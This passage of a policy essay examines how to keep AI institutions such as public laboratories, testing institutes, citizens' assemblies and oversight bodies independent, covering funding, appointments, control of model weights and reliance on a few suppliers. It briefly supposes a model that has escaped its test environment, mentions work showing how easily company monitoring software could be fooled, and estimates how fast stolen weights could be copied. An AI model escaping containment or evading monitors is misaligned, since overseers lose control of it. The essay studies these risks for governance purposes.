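A dishonest director could leave the worst decisions out of these records. Outside auditors could compare the records with computer logs and interview staff, but each auditor who saw dangerous material would add to the risk of a leak. Audits also take time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it, which would show whether checking was falling behind.

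### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen largely by lottery to study a question and make recommendations. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to set the pace of frontier AI.

The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. If S is the value of a safe, shared slowdown and H is the smaller but certain value of racing ahead, a company should slow down if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do the same is greater than H/S. With S at 10 and H at 4, it needs to be more than 40% confident. If it has five rivals and thinks each has an 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is 33%,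 so it races, but raising each rival's chance to 85% brings the total to 44%, which is enough for it to slow down.

A little more trust could therefore change the outcome. Landemore and Tang argue that trust requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. In their view, evaluators who are hired by companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

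The comparison holds only if the racers would prefer a shared slowdown to winning. Reassurance from an assembly would not sway a government that wanted a lead even after its rivals had stopped. An assembly also cannot make the US or Chinese government comply.

Citizens' assemblies are slow. France's convention on the end of life brought 185 citizens together for nine meetings, according to Democracy Technologies. A smaller assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and its final report appeared in February 2026. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that its 40 members produced 20 proposals. This is fast enough for deciding how much risk society should accept, but too slow for deciding what to do about a model that has just escaped its test environment.

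Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a faster start. Public consultation through AI companies' chatbots would begin within months, followed by online deliberation and eventually national and global assemblies. This faster start would reduce independence, because the companies would control the models that summarised people's answers. Landemore acknowledges this and cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that AI models often expressed more extreme values than the average person surveyed.

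A standing council would remove the need to recruit a new assembly each time. One proposal in Tech Policy Press would give 100 citizens two-year terms after a three-month briefing. The US government's AI testing centre would probably help prepare the briefing, which would give officials influence over what members learned. Voters couldn't remove members of a council or an assembly either, so a parliament should keep the final decision and be required to respond publicly to the members' recommendations.

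### Dividing power among several bodies

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. A country could give the first to a laboratory, the second to a testing institute and the third to a regulator. Tucker's rules support separating at least the laboratory from the testing institute, because an agency should combine several missions only if each meets the conditions for delegation. Building frontier models fails several of those conditions, so a laboratory that builds such models should not also run the official tests.

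Sharing control over decisions among several bodies is safer than giving each body its own copy of the model. Someone who wants to force through a release that needs three bodies' approval has to win over all three, whereas a thief needs to steal from only one body that holds the model weights. If four copies each have an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing at least one that year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

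Requiring several approvals also takes longer than requiring one and makes it easier to avoid blame. Alexander Hamilton warned that shared executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", a line the *Slaughter* majority quoted. After a harmful release, the laboratory could point to the testers' approval, the testers could say they had only reported results, and the regulator could say it had relied on both. The founding law would need to state which body is responsible for the final decision.

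## Which independence mechanisms carry over to frontier AI?

Legislators and founders designed most independence protections for slower-moving institutions. A central bank or a television channel does much the same job every year at much the same cost. Frontier AI changes quickly, has military uses and depends on a few suppliers. A protection that works for a body that tests models may therefore not work for one that builds them.

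| Protection | What made it work elsewhere | Body that builds models | Body that supplies compute | Body that oversees others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected terms | Courts enforce them, and politicians can't easily abolish the post | Partly | Partly | Yes, if it only reports |
| Plural appointment | No single election or funder decides the majority | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few experts have no ties to companies |
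| Income of its own | The payer can't withhold it, and it keeps up with costs | Not at the frontier | Mostly, from users' fees | Yes, from compulsory fees |
| Funding set by a third party | Costs are predictable, and a court can enforce the figure | Not at the frontier | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow, measurable goal | Outsiders can regularly check the results | No | Yes | Partly |
| Civilian-purpose clause | The military can get what it wants elsewhere | Only behind the frontier | Partly | Partly |
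| Outside operator | It can hire freely, and the sponsor leaves the methods to it | For hiring, not for goals | Yes | Yes, if it has no AI business |
| Endowment | Costs grow more slowly than investments | Only behind the frontier | Possible but expensive | Yes |
| Published decisions | Readers can judge them and have the power to act | Partly | Yes | Yes, without dangerous details |

### Costs that outgrow a budget

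If the cost of a frontier model keeps growing 3.5-fold each year, a four-year settlement like the one for German broadcasters, based on the first year's cost, would cover only about 2% of the fourth year's cost. An expert commission could still estimate the cost of a fixed task, such as building a model that drafts hospital letters in every official language. The builder would then have a stable budget but would have to give up building frontier models.

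A compute supplier has steadier costs once it has bought its machines, but it eventually has to replace them. If a €1 billion computer lasts five years, replacing it costs an average of €200 million a year. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need €5 billion to cover that, before electricity and staff. User fees are a more practical source of income. Since AI companies would probably pay the most, the founding law should reserve a share of the machine for researchers and public services.

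### No equivalent of an inflation target

A compute supplier can have a goal almost as clear as a central bank's. A law could require it to deliver a set number of chip-hours, with fixed shares for universities, hospitals and small companies, and to publish the figures every month.

An institution that builds frontier AI has no single agreed goal. Wallsten (2026) notes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that American nuclear strategists shared one objective, to minimise the probability of catastrophic war, and that AI governance has no equivalent. Even "AI safety" has at least four meanings, from making an AI pursue the intended goals to designing the institutions that govern it.

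An overseer can measure particular dangers. *Artificial intelligence update*, by Britain's AI minister (Narayan, 2026), cites tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But at that rate, models would outgrow a test within ten months even if its hardest task were four times longer than they can reliably complete today. The Federal Reserve has kept the same inflation target since 2012, whereas an AI institute would have to rewrite its tests constantly, and anyone who controlled the rewriting could redirect the institute.

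The institute should therefore choose its own tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, leaves the decision on acceptable risk to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. It lists the lack of defined risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

A measurable goal can also distort an institution's work. Wallsten thinks institutions drift towards whatever they can measure, and gives national testing institutes as an example. An institute could meet its target every month and still miss a danger that nobody had designed a test for.

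### Military value and weights that can be copied

NASA kept its civilian purpose largely because the armed forces could get spy satellites elsewhere. A public body that held the best model in the country would not have that protection. A public laboratory a year or two behind the frontier might have it, because a defence ministry could license better models from companies.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 paper on open-weight and sovereign AI, argues that a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon does not arise when the government controls the weights. That is true because the government no longer needs anyone's consent. An institution that wants to keep the right to refuse therefore largely loses it when it hands over the first copy of the weights.

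Publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone the means to build the next model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about models trained on undisclosed data with computers that only the developer can use. A military with a copy of such a model would still want the developer's help to replace it, because frontier models would handle cyber tasks eight times longer after 15 months if the trend in those tasks continued. The developer would therefore get more lasting influence from its staff and computers than from the weights, unless the military hired the staff.

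A compute supplier can refuse military customers but can't easily see what a civilian contractor is computing. Even if an overseer refuses weapons work, an intelligence service may still want the software flaws the overseer finds.

### A few suppliers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models.

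The administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). If a company shares a model 30 days before release, an interruption of that length leaves only 13 days for testing.

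A 14-year term for its director and a billion-pound endowment would not have guaranteed AISI access to the models. A legal right of access would help more, and the MPs' report lists its absence as the second of the ten gaps. But the report also notes that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. If British law required a company to share a model and an American order required it to withhold the model, the company would probably follow the American order and delay its British launch.

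Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access to models. It could develop testing software, help set standards for British assurance firms, and research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. The institute would then be harder to cut off, but it would learn less about the most powerful models before their public release.

Builders have the same problem with other supplies. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that only a few actors can currently provide the data and compute that open models need. They want public institutions to provide both, but those institutions would still have to buy chips.

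### A small pool of experts

Dividing appointments among several groups works for all three kinds of body, but the candidates often have other ties. Matt Clifford, chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, planned to keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. The chair of the Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung's dual role is less troubling because AISI is already part of the government, but a statute meant to separate the two would have to prohibit it.

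Most trustees don't need to be AI experts, provided that the institution's staff have the technical knowledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues outline an independent body that would judge companies' answers about who can stop their systems. Its members would include people from public health, institutional investment and law as well as AI safety. Recruiting from several fields makes it easier to find people with no stake in an AI company.

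### Protections that need each other

A government that can't dismiss a director may cut the budget instead. Suppose there are four ways to capture an institution, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding in any year, independently of the others. The institution then has a 13% chance of avoiding capture for ten years. Closing one route raises the chance to 21%, while halving the risk on all four raises it to 36%. In reality, closing one route would help even less, because anyone trying to capture the institution would put more effort into the others.

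Several protections do little by themselves:

- Protected terms also need a barrier to abolition, which Slovakia's public broadcaster lacked.
- An endowment needs an institution that controls its own hiring. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on long-term risks, had millions of pounds from outside donors. Wallsten recounts that its host faculty froze its fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew contracts, and the university closed it in 2024.
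- A civilian-purpose clause needs physical control of the weights.
- A duty to publish needs a right to information. An overseer that sees only what a company chooses to show it can publish everything it knows and still mislead people.

### Three proposals to borrow these protections

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024, Lawfare) argues that AI companies could protect their safety staff much as Congress protected independent agencies. At the time, OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangers and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send cases to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group, its members rotated every year, and the company's framework did not protect them from dismissal. The board therefore depended on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed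 to restrain the chief executive.

Caputo proposes that the board approve these appointments, that both groups be protected from removal, and that their money come from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and divert resources, and that companies would still need outside regulation. Caputo also notes that American courts were turning against independent agencies. The Supreme Court has since ended removal protection at the Federal Trade Commission, one of Caputo's models, but that ruling doesn't stop a private company from promising its staff similar protection.

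Enforcement is a bigger difficulty, because an employee dismissed in breach of contract can usually win compensation but not the job back, and OpenAI could easily afford the compensation. The protection would work better if senior safety staff could be dismissed only by the board, and the board had to record its reasons. Few companies have such a rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that most have documented no independent oversight of safety decisions. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board committee responsible for AI safety, and both scored 90%.

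Wallsten, an economist who heads the think tank Technology Policy Institute, proposes an endowed research institute where about 14 scholars would study how companies and governments compete over AI and which rules would change their behaviour. A $250 million endowment from AI companies and foundations, which they could not take back, would cover costs of about $12 million a year. Donors would have no board seats or veto, and trustees would serve staggered terms. The institute would be well away from Washington to keep its distance from politicians.

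Spending $12 million a year from $250 million is plausible but a little tight. That is a rate of 4.8%, and a more cautious 4% would require $300 million. Wallsten also recognises that founders have the most influence when they choose the first board and write its mandate. A rule against donor seats doesn't prevent donors from agreeing on friendly trustees beforehand.

The institute would not need access to unreleased models, so no AI company could threaten to withdraw that access. Wallsten compares the institute to RAND, whose scholars helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence without needing uranium. But it would also produce an annual assessment of whether companies' safety frameworks change what they do. Outsiders can compare companies' published promises with what is published about their conduct, but METR had to work inside Anthropic to discover how easily a person could fool the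 company's monitoring software.

Wallsten gives several reasons the plan might be wrong. Regulation could entrench the largest companies, and controlling AI could require controlling ordinary computing. Existing institutions might be good enough, or several smaller ones might do better than one. Most fundamentally, the institute may have no well-defined problem to solve. Wallsten replies that wasting $12 million a year would do much less harm than discovering in a decade that governments had built their rules on bad ideas. That argument is reasonable at that price, but it would not justify a laboratory costing billions. Wallsten would also have outsiders review the institute, and would redesign or close it if it had informed no decision after five years.

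**An independent AISI.** The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposes making the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) a statutory technical body at arm's length from ministers. AISI would develop tests and standards and support outside assessments of companies, but it would not regulate them. The paper argues that regulatory powers would damage companies' trust in the institute. It also cautions against defining the institute's role only in terms of national security. Five months later, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

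The paper suggests the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, as a model. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department, and a separate regulator enforces the law. The paper warns against repeating the experience of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government planned to make independent but never did. It says the centre was less effective because of its lack of independence.

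Others want a body with more power. The campaign group ControlAI would turn AISI into the regulator, and Parliament's human rights committee wants a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). AISI had no legal powers when its access was interrupted in September, which weakens the argument that it must avoid them to keep companies' cooperation. But a tester that also issues fines has a reason to defend its past decisions. The Guardian model could avoid this by giving a separate regulator the power to demand models, which it would use when AISI asked.

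### A charter for a public laboratory

Suppose that five medium-sized democracies create a laboratory by treaty to train models for hospitals, schools and scientists. It starts about a year behind the frontier and costs €1 billion a year. Half of that buys chips and half pays for staff, electricity and everything else. Its charter has seven clauses:

1. **Trustees.** Nine trustees serve single six-year terms, three of which end every two years. Each government chooses one, and the countries' science academies jointly choose the other four. A tribunal can remove a trustee for misconduct, but the trustee stays in post until it rules.
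2. **Mission.** The laboratory does no work for military requirements. The governments set its civilian priorities in public every four years, and seven trustees must approve any other change.
3. **Money.** Governments commit their contributions four years ahead, and none provides more than a quarter. A reserve of €750 million sits outside the host country.
4. **Weights.** The laboratory publishes its safer models. It encrypts the others and divides the key among the five countries, four of which must agree to unlock them.
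5. **Computers.** The laboratory owns its chips, keeps them at sites in two countries and buys at least a quarter from a second supplier.
6. **Safety staff.** The trustees appoint the head of safety, and the laboratory's director can't dismiss them.
7. **Publication.** The laboratory publishes every government order and every condition imposed by a supplier within 30 days.

A new government in the host country might announce that it has dismissed all nine trustees. The charter gives it no power to do so, and if police occupied one site, the trustees could meet at the other. These clauses could protect the board from one government for years, though the laboratory might lose the building and computers in that country. They would not protect it from all five governments, which could amend the treaty together. Ratification by five parliaments would probably take a year or more, during which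 the trustees could publish their work. The drawback is that three trustees can block a sensible change of mission, and an incompetent one can stay for six years.

If the largest contributor stopped paying, the laboratory would lose up to €250 million a year, and the reserve would cover the gap for three years. If every government stopped, the reserve would pay for staff and electricity for 18 months but buy no new chips. On the current trend, frontier models would by then complete cyber tasks about 12 times longer than at the start of that period. The laboratory would survive, but few scientists would want to use its models. The reserve also costs as much as 18 months of chip purchases, so setting it aside would weaken the laboratory from the start.

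If the military demands the weights, the charter lets the trustees refuse, and a general who seized the encrypted files could not open them without parts of the key from four countries. But the weights are exposed while the model is running. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and someone could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Limiting the connection to 10 megabits per second would increase that to about nine days. The slower connection could still carry text answers to a few thousand people at once, but it could not support a national service.

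Soldiers inside the data centre would not need the connection. Staff could shut the machines down within seconds, so the protection would depend on whether they reached the switch before the soldiers did. It would also not cover published models, which any army could download. The ban has a downside for civilians too, because the laboratory could not give a restricted model to a military cyber unit defending hospitals. If the charter allowed an exception for defence, ministries would try to widen it.

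**The main chip supplier withdraws.** The charter offers the least protection in this case. The laboratory's existing chips would keep working, but if it normally replaces a fifth of them each year, it would have 60% left after two years without deliveries. It could run its current models for longer, but would soon struggle to train competitive new ones. The second supplier would help if the first had withdrawn for commercial reasons, but not if both were American and the US government had ordered the cut-off. Using two kinds of chip also means paying engineers to maintain two sets of software and losing some bulk discounts.

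The choice of members could protect the laboratory better than any clause about computers. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories need, so the United States would have more to lose from cutting off a laboratory that had them as members. Those governments would still have to be willing to risk a trade dispute over the laboratory.

### The same attacks on an oversight body

Suppose Parliament makes a testing institute independent by statute. The institute costs £70 million a year. AISI would receive about £67 million a year if the £400 million reported by the Tony Blair Institute were spread over six years. The testing institute's chair serves one seven-year term, which only a vote of both Houses can end early. The institute keeps two years' costs in reserve, owns enough computers to test open-weight models, and reports software flaws to the developer before telling anyone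 else. A separate regulator can demand unreleased models on the institute's behalf.

| Attack | What holds | For how long | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers try to dismiss the chair | The need for a vote in both Houses | Until both agree, or about a year if ministers have to override the Lords with a new law | Parliament can't quickly replace a poor chair |
| The Treasury cuts the budget | A reserve of £140 million | Two years | The government must provide two years' money in advance |
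| The military wants unpublished software flaws | The duty to tell the developer first | Until ministers obtain a lawful secrecy order | Intelligence services lose flaws that developers fix |
| A major AI company withholds its models | The regulator's legal power and tests of open-weight models | Open-weight tests can continue, several months behind the frontier | Some companies may launch later in Britain |

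The institute withstands a budget cut better than the laboratory does, because it doesn't have to keep buying more chips to stay useful. A full endowment would cost about £1.75 billion at a 4% spending rate.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has neither an endowment nor a founding statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the centre's funding precarious and puts its budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's. Bills from both parties would establish the centre by law, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends that Congress make it permanent, with adequate funding and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress could still cut its funding in any annual budget.

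Withheld models are harder to deal with than missing money. The institute's easiest defence is to publish a list of every model it asks for and doesn't receive. AISI's director acknowledged that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, and the White House reversed its policy less than three weeks after Politico reported it. Publicity may not have caused the reversal, but customers and legislators can object to a refusal only if they know about it.
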